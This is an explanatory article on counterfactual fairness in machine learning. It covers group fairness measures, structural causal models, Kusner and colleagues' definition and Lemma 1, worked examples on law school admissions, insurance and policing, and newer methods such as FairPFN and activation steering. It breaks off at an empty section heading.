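# Counterfactual fairness for individuals and its use in assessing language models

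## Which ideas from fairness and causal inference does it build on?

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Roughly, a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the standard for machine learning in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It builds on earlier attempts by computer scientists to define a fair algorithm, and on an existing mathematics of cause and effect that gives "would have been" an exact meaning.

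Suppose a law school wants to predict an applicant's first-year grade. The applicant's race or sex is the protected attribute, A, which should not unfairly influence the school's decision. The rest of the applicant's file, such as college grades and the entrance exam score, is X. Relevant background variables that the school cannot observe, such as how much the applicant knows, are U. The grade the applicant actually earns is Y. The school cannot know Y at admission, so it uses a predictor, Ŷ, which is a rule that estimates Y from the information the school has.

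Y is a grade that somebody gave, so closeness to Y is an imperfect measure of how good Ŷ is. If professors mark one group more harshly, or if students from one group more often have to work nights to pay their fees, the grades reflect that, and so will the predictions of a model fitted to them. Kusner and colleagues use real law school data as their illustration, and they believe that race and sex bias the exam score, the college grades and the first-year grade itself. Several of the best-known fairness measures nonetheless treat Y as the truth.

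### Measures of fairness

The simplest measure is fairness through unawareness, which leaves A out of the predictor's inputs so that Ŷ depends on X alone. But X often reveals A. A home address and a list of student societies, for example, may be enough to infer it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features "redundant encodings".

Individual fairness starts from pairs of people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, want similar people to get similar predictions, and they make this exact with a metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between any two people x and y for the task at hand. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and the requirement is

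D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. With the usual choice of D and a yes-or-no decision, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chance of admission by at most ten percentage points. A school that gives everyone the same chance passes trivially, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful classifier among those that pass.

What counts as fair then depends on the metric d. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to a suitable metric is among the hardest parts of their framework. They want the metric to be public, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. In the law school example, a metric that compares raw exam scores includes the effects of whatever raised or lowered them, and correcting for those effects requires an account of what caused them.

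Other measures compare whole groups. To keep the formulas short, let Y = 1 mean that a student does well in the first year and Ŷ = 1 that the school predicts so, and let A be 0 or 1. The vertical bar reads "given". Demographic parity is the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Demographic parity requires a school that predicts success for 60% of men to predict it for 60% of women too. Hardt and colleagues object that a school could choose carefully among the men, pick women at random and still satisfy this requirement, as long as it picked the same percentage of each. They also point out that even a perfect predictor violates the requirement whenever men and women actually succeed at different rates.

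They propose equalized odds instead, which compares only people with the same real outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The case y = 1 equalizes true positive rates, so students who will do well have the same chance of a favourable prediction in both groups. The case y = 0 equalizes false positive rates, so among students who will not do well, the school wrongly predicts success for the same share in both groups. Equality of opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only the case y = 1.

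A perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues count this as a strength, which it is if Y is sound. But if Y is a grade that harsh marking has lowered for one group, a predictor that reproduces those grades exactly also satisfies equalized odds.

Calibration turns the comparison round and begins from the prediction. Let S be a numerical score, say an estimated chance of doing well. The score is calibrated if, at every value s, people with that score do equally well in both groups:

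P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this form. A stricter form also requires the score to be a correct probability, so that in each group, seven in ten of the people who score 0.7 do well.

Calibration and equal error rates conflicted in the debate over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not take race as an input, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes, so it passes the test of unawareness. But in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Defenders of the tool replied that it was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same risk for both groups.

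Both sides were right about the numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a strictly calibrated score can also be balanced between groups only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (the share of each group with Y = 1). Balance means that the groups have the same average score among people who turn out positive, and the same average score among people who turn out negative. Chouldechova derived a related result for yes-or-no ratings. If a high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups but sometimes wrong, and base rates differ, then the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Base rates did differ in the COMPAS data, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

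Such theorems leave open which measure to give up, and the group measures themselves offer little help in choosing. Hardt and colleagues call their own criterion "oblivious", meaning that one can check it knowing only how often each combination of Y, A and Ŷ occurs. The same is true of demographic parity. They also show that two situations can produce identical frequencies even though the variables depend on one another in different ways, and that we might well call one situation fair and the other unfair. In the law school's case, a gap in grades could come from biased marking or from unequal schooling years earlier, and a table of frequencies may not reveal which. Carey and Wu (2022) also point out in *The Fairness Field Guide* that statistical measures of this kind give a guarantee to the average member of a group but not to any particular person.

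*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) classifies fairness notions as associative or causal, and as group-level or individual-level. Equalized odds is associative and group-level, whereas counterfactual fairness is causal and individual-level, so it needs a model of how the data came about.

### Causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable in the model, that show how the variable gets its value from its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, which has the advantage that nobody disputes how a grill works:

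- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the connection, the igniter and the meat are each 0 or 1. With everything on and the knob at 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

A causal graph represents the same model with an arrow from each cause to what it directly affects. Here the arrows run from the knob to the gas level, from the gas level to the flame, and from the flame to the meat. Researchers usually assume that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph. A variable's descendants are the variables you can reach by following the arrows forward from it and, by convention, the variable itself. The cooked meat is therefore a descendant of the flame, but the knob is not. The graph shows which variables depend on which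 but, unlike the equations, not by how much.

The equations are causal, and more than a summary of data, because of the rule for interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. If we set the flame to 1 by hand, the meat comes out rare but the knob stays at 3, because only the flame's descendants change in response. Merely seeing a low flame, by contrast, would suggest that somebody had turned the knob down. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this theory, writes do(x) for the intervention to distinguish it from the observation x. The rule assumes that the other mechanisms stay the same, but Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) warn in *Causal Inference* that in real systems they may not. For example, a treatment can change how a patient behaves in ways that the model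 leaves out.

A simple model of the law school example has arrows from A and U to both the exam score X and the first-year grade Y. X and Y are therefore descendants of A, but U is not, because by definition nothing in the model causes a background variable. A full model also needs a probability distribution for U, because U varies between applicants and the school cannot observe it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

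*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts the questions one can ask about such a system into three levels. Below, x and y are values of any cause and effect.

1. Association, P(y | x): how likely is y, given that we see x? What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
2. Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if we bring x about? Will my headache go if I take aspirin?
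3. Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): how likely is it that y would have occurred under x, given that in fact x′ and y′ occurred? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Information from one level is generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Pearl argues that a shop's sales records, however many it has, cannot show what happens if it doubles the price, unless it has doubled the price before under the same conditions. Experiments are not enough for the third level either, because nobody can rerun a trial on the patients who received a drug, this time without it.

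Counterfactual fairness depends on the difference between the second level (interventions) and the third (counterfactuals), which is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly guess a coin toss, and you say heads and lose. As an intervention, guessing tails is worth no more than guessing heads, since either wins half the time. But given that you said heads and lost, the coin must have come up tails, so you would be $10,000 richer had you said tails. The counterfactual takes into account how the coin fell, which was still open when you guessed. This is why *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically forward-looking and counterfactual ones as backward-looking.

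The law school's question is backward-looking. Given an applicant's sex, race and actual exam score, what would the score have been had the applicant belonged to another group? *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the general form as the distribution of an outcome under one value of a cause, among those who actually had a different value.

### Computing a counterfactual

Given a structural causal model, Pearl's method answers such a question in three steps. Take the simplest possible equation for the exam score, on an artificial scale:

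X = A + U.

An applicant has A = 1 and X = 3.

1. Abduction: infer the background variable from what we observe. Since 3 = 1 + U, this applicant has U = 2.
2. Action: replace the actual value of A with the imagined one, A = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on A, keeping U as it was. The score becomes X = 0 + 2 = 2.

So this applicant would have scored 2 with A = 0. The calculation does not use another applicant who has A = 0 and also scored 3, because that applicant has U = 3 and is, in the model, a different sort of person. Kusner and colleagues use this same equation to distinguish comparing two people who match on X from asking about one person in two circumstances.

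Usually the evidence does not determine U exactly. Suppose the school learns only whether an applicant scored at least 3, and U is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. An applicant with A = 1 who passed must have U equal to 2, 3 or 4, each now with probability one third. If A is set to 0, the applicant still passes if U is 3 or 4 but fails if it is 2, so the counterfactual probability of passing is two thirds. In general, abduction produces a distribution over U, and therefore a distribution over counterfactual outcomes, which is why Kusner and colleagues state their requirement for distributions of predictions and not for single values.

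Chance also affects a language model's output. A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one word or word fragment at a time, computing a probability for each possible next piece. The software commonly picks the next piece at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, so when a single answer changes after the prompt is changed, the new prompt may not be the cause.

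## What does counterfactual fairness require of a predictor?

The three steps for computing a counterfactual exam score also work for a prediction. Kusner and colleagues take a causal model as given, and call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for any record X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y and for every value a′ that A could take. This is Definition 5 of their paper.

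Both sides of the formula condition on the same evidence, the applicant's actual file x and actual group a, which appear after the vertical bar. In the abduction step, the school uses this evidence to infer the background variables U. It does not change the applicant's group at this stage, because the file is evidence only about the real world, where it was produced.

The subscript A←a sets A to the value it already has, so the left side is the distribution of the prediction in the actual world. On the right, A←a′ sets A to a different value and leaves U unchanged. The equations then determine the values of A's descendants, such as the exam score, and the predictor uses those values. The "(U)" after Ŷ means that the prediction in either world depends on the background variables. The equation has to hold for every y, so the whole distribution of predictions must match, not just the average.

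The school knows only that the applicant with A = 1 scored at least 3 on the exam. If the rule sets Ŷ = 1 for everyone with that score, the left side, which is the probability that Ŷ = 1 given this applicant's record, equals 1. With A set to 0, the same applicant would have scored at least 3 with a probability of only two thirds, so the right side equals two thirds. Because the two sides differ, the rule is unfair to this applicant.

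Counterfactual fairness does not require a predictor to be accurate. A school that predicts the same grade for everyone satisfies the definition, and so does one that predicts grades by tossing a coin. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed the definition, makes this point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

### One person in two worlds

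Definition 5 is about individuals, although its probabilities can make it look like a statement about a group, since many people may share the record x and a. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that the randomness is in the background variables U. One setting of U describes one person at one point in time. For each setting that fits the record, the definition compares a person with the same person given a different A. Kusner and colleagues relate this to the idea that A should not be a cause of the prediction in any individual case.

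Comparing two applicants with the same file can give the opposite result from the counterfactual test. In the model X = A + U, two applicants from different groups with the same score X differ in U. The predictor Ŷ = U therefore gives them different predictions, but it is counterfactually fair because neither prediction would have changed if the applicant had been in the other group. The predictor Ŷ = X gives them the same prediction, but it is counterfactually unfair because each applicant would have received a different prediction in the other group.

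Silva considers two candidates with the same college grades, one of whom has a disability that reduces study time. A fair predictor can combine the grades each candidate would have with and without the disability. If nobody's grades would be worse without it, this predictor will rate the disabled candidate at least as highly as the other. Matching the candidates on their grades would miss the disability's effect on those grades.

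Averages over a population can also hide what happens to individuals. In an example adapted from Loftus and colleagues, X is 1 for people born on odd days and 0 for people born on even days, the two groups are equally large, and the school predicts success whenever A = X. If we set everyone's A to 1, half the population gets a favourable prediction, and if we set everyone's A to 0, the other half does. The average effect of A is therefore zero, but changing A flips every person's prediction, so Definition 5 fails for all of them.

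How much of a person stays fixed depends on what the modeller counts as U. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) hold only a student's underlying ability fixed. They redraw the remaining noise in the counterfactual world because they attribute it to outside disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour during homework. Their requirement therefore allows a student's predicted grade to differ between the two worlds because the neighbour was noisy in only one, as long as the distribution of predictions for students of that ability is the same in both. Counting the neighbour's noise as part of U makes the requirement stricter, because the noise must then stay fixed too.

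### Red cars and arrests

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with the Red Car example, in which an insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive driving (U) causes both accidents and a preference for red cars. People of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Let A be 0 or 1 equally often, let U have mean 0 and variance 1 and be independent of A, and let X be a score for how much a driver likes red cars:

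X = 2A + U, Y = U.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and fits a linear regression of Y on X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, and the variance is 4 × ¼ + 1 = 2, so the slope is 0.5. Since X averages 1 and Y averages 0, the fitted rule is

Ŷ = 0.5X − 0.5.

A driver with A = 1 and U = 1 has X = 3, and the rule predicts 1.0. If A had been 0, the same driver, driving exactly the same way, would have had X = 1 and a prediction of 0.0. On average, the rule predicts 0.5 for people with A = 1 and −0.5 for people with A = 0, although the true average is 0 in both groups. The insurer therefore overcharges one race even though it has never looked at anyone's race.

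Now let the insurer regress Y on both X and A. The result is

Ŷ = X − 2A,

which equals U and so predicts Y perfectly. For the same driver it gives 3 − 2 = 1 in the actual world and 1 − 0 = 1 in the counterfactual one. Race contributes 2A to the liking for red cars, and the regression can subtract that contribution only if it has A to work with. So here leaving A out creates the unfairness, and putting A in removes it. Silva takes the example to show that a predictor should generally use the protected attribute, but indirectly, as a way of getting at U.

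Adding A does not always help. In the High Crime example, a city wants to estimate crime by neighbourhood to allocate police. Its data include each resident's race A, neighbourhood X and arrests Y. Segregated housing makes X depend on A. Socioeconomic factors and policing practices, U, influence both where people live and how likely the police are to arrest them. Unlike in the Red Car example, Y also depends on X, because neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests.

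Keep X = 2A + U, now as a score for how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood, and let Y = U + X. Since U = X − 2A, we can write

Y = (X − 2A) + X = 2X − 2A.

Y is an exact linear function of X and A, so a regression on both predicts it without error. Substituting for X gives Y = 2U + 2A. A resident with A = 1 and U = 1 gets a prediction of 4, but would have got 2 with A = 0. The predictions therefore include the effect that race has on arrest records through housing and patrols.

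The same algebra works for any linear version. If X = αA + βU and Y = γU + θX, then the prediction is (γ + βθ)U + αθA, and changing A from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by αθ. The appendix by Kusner and colleagues gives a different coefficient on U, which cannot be right when an exact fit is available, but the difference does not affect the term in A or their conclusion.

They add a case in which A affects Y directly. A university wants to predict success after graduation from academic results, and gender discrimination affects both. With X = 2A + U and Y = U + A, the regression on X and A gives X − A, which is 2 for a student with A = 1 and U = 1 but would have been 1 had A been 0. The same is true of the law school if bias affects first-year grades as well as exam scores. The regression has the same inputs in all three examples, but whether it is fair depends on how Y comes about.

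### A condition that guarantees fairness

Kusner and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that, whatever causes Y, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of the non-descendants of A.

The proof follows the three steps. Let Ŷ = g(W), where W is one or more non-descendants of A and g is some function. Suppose the background variables have the value u. Setting A to a or to a′ replaces only the equation for A, so only A and its descendants can change. W and g(W) therefore have the same values in both worlds, for every u. Both sides of Definition 5 condition on the same record, so they also use the same distribution over u. Therefore g(W) has the same distribution on both sides, as the definition requires.

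Background variables U are not descendants of A, so any function of U is counterfactually fair. In the High Crime example, the best prediction of Y from U alone is 2U + 1, since 2A averages 1. It predicts 3 for the resident above in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. Whether this predictor is fair depends on the causal model, because policing practices count as background only because the city's analyst has drawn no arrow from race to them.

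The lemma works in one direction only: a predictor can take descendants of A as inputs and still be fair, if their dependence on A cancels out. The Red Car rule X − 2A is one example. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, construct another that does not even need A. Let X = 2A + U again, but with U equal to 0 or 1. X is then 0 or 1 for people with A = 0, and 2 or 3 for people with A = 1. Changing A always changes X, but never changes whether X is even, so a predictor that uses only that fact is fair. (This also means that Kusner and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that any non-constant predictor based only on X is unfair in the Red Car example.)

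Such exceptions depend on exact coincidences. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function of the variables other than A is fair only if it depends solely on A's non-descendants. If all of those variables are descendants of A, only constant predictions are fair. Kusner and colleagues treat all the variables other than A in the law school's data as descendants of A, so a school that wants informative predictions has to infer something about U.

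### Same distribution or same value?

Definition 5 compares two distributions. One could instead demand that the two predictions be the same value with probability one:

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = Ŷ_A←a′(U) | X = x, A = a) = 1.

Kusner and colleagues discuss this stricter version but decide against it. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) uses "strong counterfactual fairness" for the requirement that the prediction be the same whatever value we give A.

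For a predictor that computes its output from A and X alone, the choice makes no difference. The record fixes the actual prediction, so the left side of Definition 5 puts all its probability on one value. The right side must then put all its probability on the same value, so the actual and counterfactual predictions are equal. Fawkes and Evans prove the equivalence.

A predictor that is itself random can satisfy Definition 5 but fail the stricter version. Suppose a school admits people by tossing a coin, with a separate toss in each world. Every applicant has a one in two chance in both worlds, so Definition 5 holds. But the two tosses agree only half the time, so the stricter version fails. Kusner and colleagues doubt that this extra randomness is unfair, and they seem to be right about the lottery, because an applicant who is rejected in the actual world but would have been admitted in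 the counterfactual one has had bad luck unrelated to race or sex. Similarly, when a language model samples its answers, ordinary variation between runs would count as unfairness under the stricter version.

Critics have found the original wording ambiguous. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, observe that if U means one person's value u, nothing in the formula is random, and the prediction must stay the same for every u. If U is uncertain, the requirement applies to an average over all the values of u that fit the record, so a change in one person's favour could offset a change against another. Silva replies that the capital U always stood for a random variable, and that the comparison is still individual because it compares the same person in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Later work has not settled on one reading. *FairPFN* (2025), which presents a model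 for fair prediction from tabular data, uses the version with u fixed.

I think less hangs on this than the exchange suggests.

If a yes-or-no prediction is computed from the record, the actual prediction is the same for every u consistent with that record. If it is yes, the counterfactual prediction can differ only by being no, so changes across different values of u cannot offset one another.

### What belongs in A

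Plecko and Bareinboim raise a more substantial objection about effects that cancel within one person. In their example, women at a company perform one unit better than men, and an executive with a subconscious bias pays men one unit more for the same performance. With A = 1 for men, performance is X = −A + U and salary is A + X plus noise. Substituting for X reduces the salary to U plus noise, which doesn't depend on A. Every woman would earn the same had she been a man, so the salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness even though the executive discriminates. The definition concerns the total effect of A, which is zero here because the direct effect on salary cancels the indirect effect through performance.

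Silva answers that the definition is meant for designing a predictor, not for diagnosing existing salaries. That is a fair point about its purpose, but the example remains a problem because the predictor Silva would build here, Ŷ = U, equals X + A and so also credits men with an extra unit. Silva accepts this, arguing that anyone who dislikes the result should not have chosen to remove the effect of sex on performance. Keeping that effect while forbidding the executive's bias requires a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness.

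The choice of A is a judgement of the same kind. Kusner and colleagues treat it as an input that people must supply, and the mathematics cannot correct a poor choice. Lemma 1 allows a predictor to use the causes of A, because they are not descendants of A. If A contains only a person's race, for example, the predictor may use the race of the person's mother, which would defeat the purpose. Kusner and colleagues respond that the problem is then the choice of A, and that one should typically expect A to include its own causes, a property called ancestral closure.

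Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, read that passage as an explicit requirement. Silva has since clarified that it was never one, and takes responsibility for the confusing paragraph, which came out of a discussion with reviewers. The mother's race was only meant to show why one might revisit the choice of A after drawing the causal graph. Sometimes there is good reason to leave a cause out. For example, if A is a back injury caused by years of warehouse work, an employer hiring a warehouse supervisor could reasonably count those years as experience.

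Common causes raise a similar difficulty. Plecko and Bareinboim point out that where people live may be correlated with their race without either causing the other, and that lenders who reject applicants by postcode can still harm minorities disproportionately. Loftus and colleagues would not call a predictor unfair merely because it uses such a common cause, and they argue that anyone who does find it unfair should treat that cause as another protected attribute. In the High Crime example, a prediction that rises with the neighbourhood score is unfair if the causal graph has an arrow from race to neighbourhood. If the analyst instead attributes the correlation to a common historical cause and draws no such arrow, the prediction is counterfactually fair unless somebody adds the neighbourhood or that cause to A.

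## How is a counterfactually fair predictor built, and what does it cost?

If everything observed about an applicant descends from A, a school has to infer U to make informative predictions under Lemma 1. Kusner and colleagues give a procedure for this called FairLearning. It takes a causal model as given and uses training data that record A, X and Y for each person.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from the distribution that the causal model implies for someone with that x and a. This is the abduction step. If no exact formula for the distribution exists, a standard simulation technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo can produce the draws.
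2. Replace the person with several copies, one for each draw of U, all with the person's real outcome Y.
3. Train a predictor of Y on these copies, using only U and any observed non-descendants of A as inputs.
4. For a new applicant, draw values of U given x and a, run the predictor on each, and report the average.

Race and exam scores therefore affect the prediction only as evidence about U.

Lemma 1 guarantees that the predictor from step 3 is fair, but it does not cover the average in step 4. In the earlier example, the school learns only whether an applicant scored at least 3, where X = A + U and U is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose the predictor is U. An applicant with A = 1 who passed has U equal to 2, 3 or 4, so the school reports the average, 3. If the same applicant had A = 0, they would have passed only if U were 3 or 4, and the school would have reported 3.5. If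 U were 2, they would have failed, and the school would have reported 1, the average of 0, 1 and 2. The reported number therefore changes with A even though U does not. This problem does not arise if x and a determine U exactly, because there is then nothing to average.

How precisely a record determines U depends on how much the modeller assumes. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Level 1** uses only observed non-descendants of A. The modeller needs to know which variables A affects, but nothing about how. Few records about people contain many such variables.
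- **Level 2** adds unobserved causes, such as an applicant's knowledge, which influence the observed variables with some randomness. The record then gives a distribution over U.
- **Level 3** makes every equation deterministic. For example, each variable may equal some function of its causes plus an error term. Subtracting the function from the observed value gives the error term exactly, and the error terms become the predictor's inputs.

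### The law school data

Kusner and colleagues tried Levels 2 and 3 on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It records each student's race (R), sex (S), college grade average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and first-year average (FYA), the outcome to predict. They could not use Level 1 because they believe race and sex affect both GPA and LSAT.

Their Level 2 model has one latent variable, knowledge (K):

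- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))
- FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from". The two numbers in Normal are the mean and the standard deviation, and Poisson is a distribution over whole numbers. The lower-case letters and σ are estimated from the data. The fair predictor uses only the inferred K.

The Level 3 model has no K. It gives each variable an error term that is independent of race and sex:

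- GPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + e₁
- LSAT = b₂ + r₂R + s₂S + e₂
- FYA = b₃ + r₃R + s₃S + e₃

The residual e₁ is a student's actual GPA minus the GPA predicted from race and sex alone, and e₂ is the same difference for the test score. The fair predictor estimates FYA from e₁ and e₂, so its estimate depends on how far the student's grades and scores lie above or below what the model predicts for their race and sex.

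Kusner and colleagues trained these predictors and two unfair ones on 80% of the students and measured their root mean squared error on the rest.

| Predictor | Inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Latent knowledge (Level 2) | K | 0.929 |
| Error terms (Level 3) | e₁, e₂ | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are about 5% and 6% higher than the full model's, which may make the loss look smaller than it is. Silva, discussing a later analysis of the same data by Rosenblatt and Witter, notes that the signal in the data is weak relative to the noise. Much of each error in the table therefore comes from noise that no predictor could remove, so a small rise in error can mean losing a large share of the little that is predictable. However, if first-year grades are biased, some of the full model's advantage comes from predicting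 that bias.

To test whether the predictors are fair, which the table does not show, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true and fitted it to the data. They then simulated students with their observed race and sex and again with a different race or sex, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. For the full model, the distributions shifted whenever race changed but hardly at all when sex changed. The unaware model behaved similarly, with smaller shifts. Sex made little difference because the fitted model gave it only a weak effect on GPA and almost none on LSAT.

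One could object that a method built on a causal model will look good on data simulated from that model. Kusner and colleagues reject this objection because researchers typically test causal methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions. They say the purpose is to see how the methods perform with limited data, and that checking the causal model is a separate task. This reasonably defends the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether the fair predictors would treat real applicants fairly. Comparing distributions is also a weaker test than the definition requires, because two distributions can match even if individual predictions change in opposite directions.

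### Police stops in New York

The same kind of model can estimate how race affects decisions that people have already made. Kusner and colleagues used 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. Their model includes one latent factor, which they call "criminality" and which is independent of race. Race and this factor both affect whether officers search, frisk, use force on or arrest a man, and whether they find a weapon on him. Kusner and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and do not claim that it has a solid theoretical basis.

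Police arrested 5,659 of the men. According to the model, they would have arrested 3,722 if all the men had been White and 6,439 if all had been Black Hispanic.

These totals are hard to reconcile with the model. If the latent factor is independent of race, the White men in the data should be typical of everyone stopped, so making everyone White should produce the White arrest rate of 12.1%, or about 4,670 arrests. Likewise, making everyone Black Hispanic should produce that group's rate of 19.8%, or about 7,640 arrests. Either the fitted model reproduces the arrest rates poorly, or the method of counting counterfactual arrests misses some. The direction of the difference agrees with the raw arrest rates, but the exact totals deserve little weight.

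### Newer methods

FairLearning trains a new predictor on U. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, show how to reuse an existing predictor, even an unfair one. They assume that A is independent of U, and that x and a together determine U, so each record has exactly one counterfactual. Let f(x, a) be the most accurate predictor without any fairness requirement, and let x′ be the value X would have had with a′ in place of a. For squared error or the usual classification loss, the most accurate fair predictor is then

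P(A = a) f(x, a) + P(A = a′) f(x′, a′).

The weights are the shares of the two groups in the population. A person and their counterfactual receive the same weighted average, so the prediction is counterfactually fair.

In the High Crime example, X = 2A + U and Y = 2X − 2A. The unrestricted predictor gives 4 for the resident with A = 1 and U = 1, and 2 for the same resident with A = 0. The groups are equally large, so the fair prediction is the average, 3. The best predictor based on U alone, 2U + 1, also gives 3, so under these assumptions FairLearning would reach the same answer with enough data.

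Zhou and colleagues also calculate the price of fairness. For squared error, the lowest possible error rises by

Var(A) × E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²],

where the outer average is over U. In the High Crime example, Var(A) is ¼ and the two expected outcomes always differ by 2, so the price is ¼ × 4 = 1. In the Red Car example, Y depends only on U, so fairness costs nothing. The price is therefore zero if people with the same U have the same expected outcome in both groups, and it grows with the square of the difference between them.

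The formula needs the counterfactual record x′, which nobody can observe. Zhou and colleagues show that if estimates of x′ are wrong by at most ε, and f changes by at most L for each unit change in x, the average difference between a person's two predictions is at most Lε. But knowing ε requires some knowledge of the true counterfactuals.

A method by Zuo and colleagues, summarised in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), merges the internal representations of the actual and counterfactual records, for example by averaging them, before making a single prediction. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues train neural networks to estimate the distribution of counterfactual values for A's descendants, and use these estimates to push the predictor towards fairness during training.

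*FairPFN* presents a way to avoid specifying a causal model for each new dataset. Its developers generated about 1.5 million random causal models and used each one to produce a biased dataset, then cut the arrows leaving A to produce a fair version of the outcomes. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data. The user only has to supply a table and say which column is the protected attribute.

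The synthetic models still contain causal assumptions. Different causal models can produce identical data, so the network's answer must depend partly on which models were common in its training. In all the synthetic models, A has two values and no causes.

Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, change the network itself. In a transformer, attention weights set how much each feature influences the processing of the others. Their training method penalises changes in the weights involving the protected attribute when that attribute is switched. They define fairness as giving the same prediction when the protected attribute changes and every other feature stays fixed, and they credit this definition to Kusner and colleagues.

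Dong and Quan's requirement differs from that of Kusner and colleagues, who let A's descendants change along with A. Under Dong and Quan's version, any predictor that ignores A passes. The insurer's rule 0.5X − 0.5 would therefore count as fair even though it overcharges one race, while the corrected rule X − 2A would not.

Dong and Quan's synthetic test does not close this gap. On data with a protected attribute X₁ and a correlated feature X₂, the penalty reduced their measure of unfairness from 0.0085 to zero. They describe X₁ as affecting the outcome through X₂, but their equations generate X₁ from X₂. If those equations are read causally, X₂ is not a descendant of X₁, so a predictor could use X₂ and still be counterfactually fair.

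Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compare the two kinds of counterfactual. They take a transformer that predicts outcomes from tables and, without changing its weights, add a correction to its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They compute the correction from the difference between the activations for actual and counterfactual records. In one kind of counterfactual record, only race changes. In the other, a language model also proposes changes to features that race might affect.

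Anderson and colleagues tested the corrections on COMPAS data and on a model of infection risk in young children. On the infection data, the correction learned by changing only race reduced the average effect of race on predicted probabilities by 0.154, but accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. The correction learned from the language model's counterfactuals reduced the effect by 0.021 and left accuracy unchanged. The two reductions are not directly comparable, because they measured each against its own set of counterfactuals. On the COMPAS data, however, a correction of the same strength learned by changing only race increased the measured effect of race by 0.165.

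### Could everyone do better under another policy?

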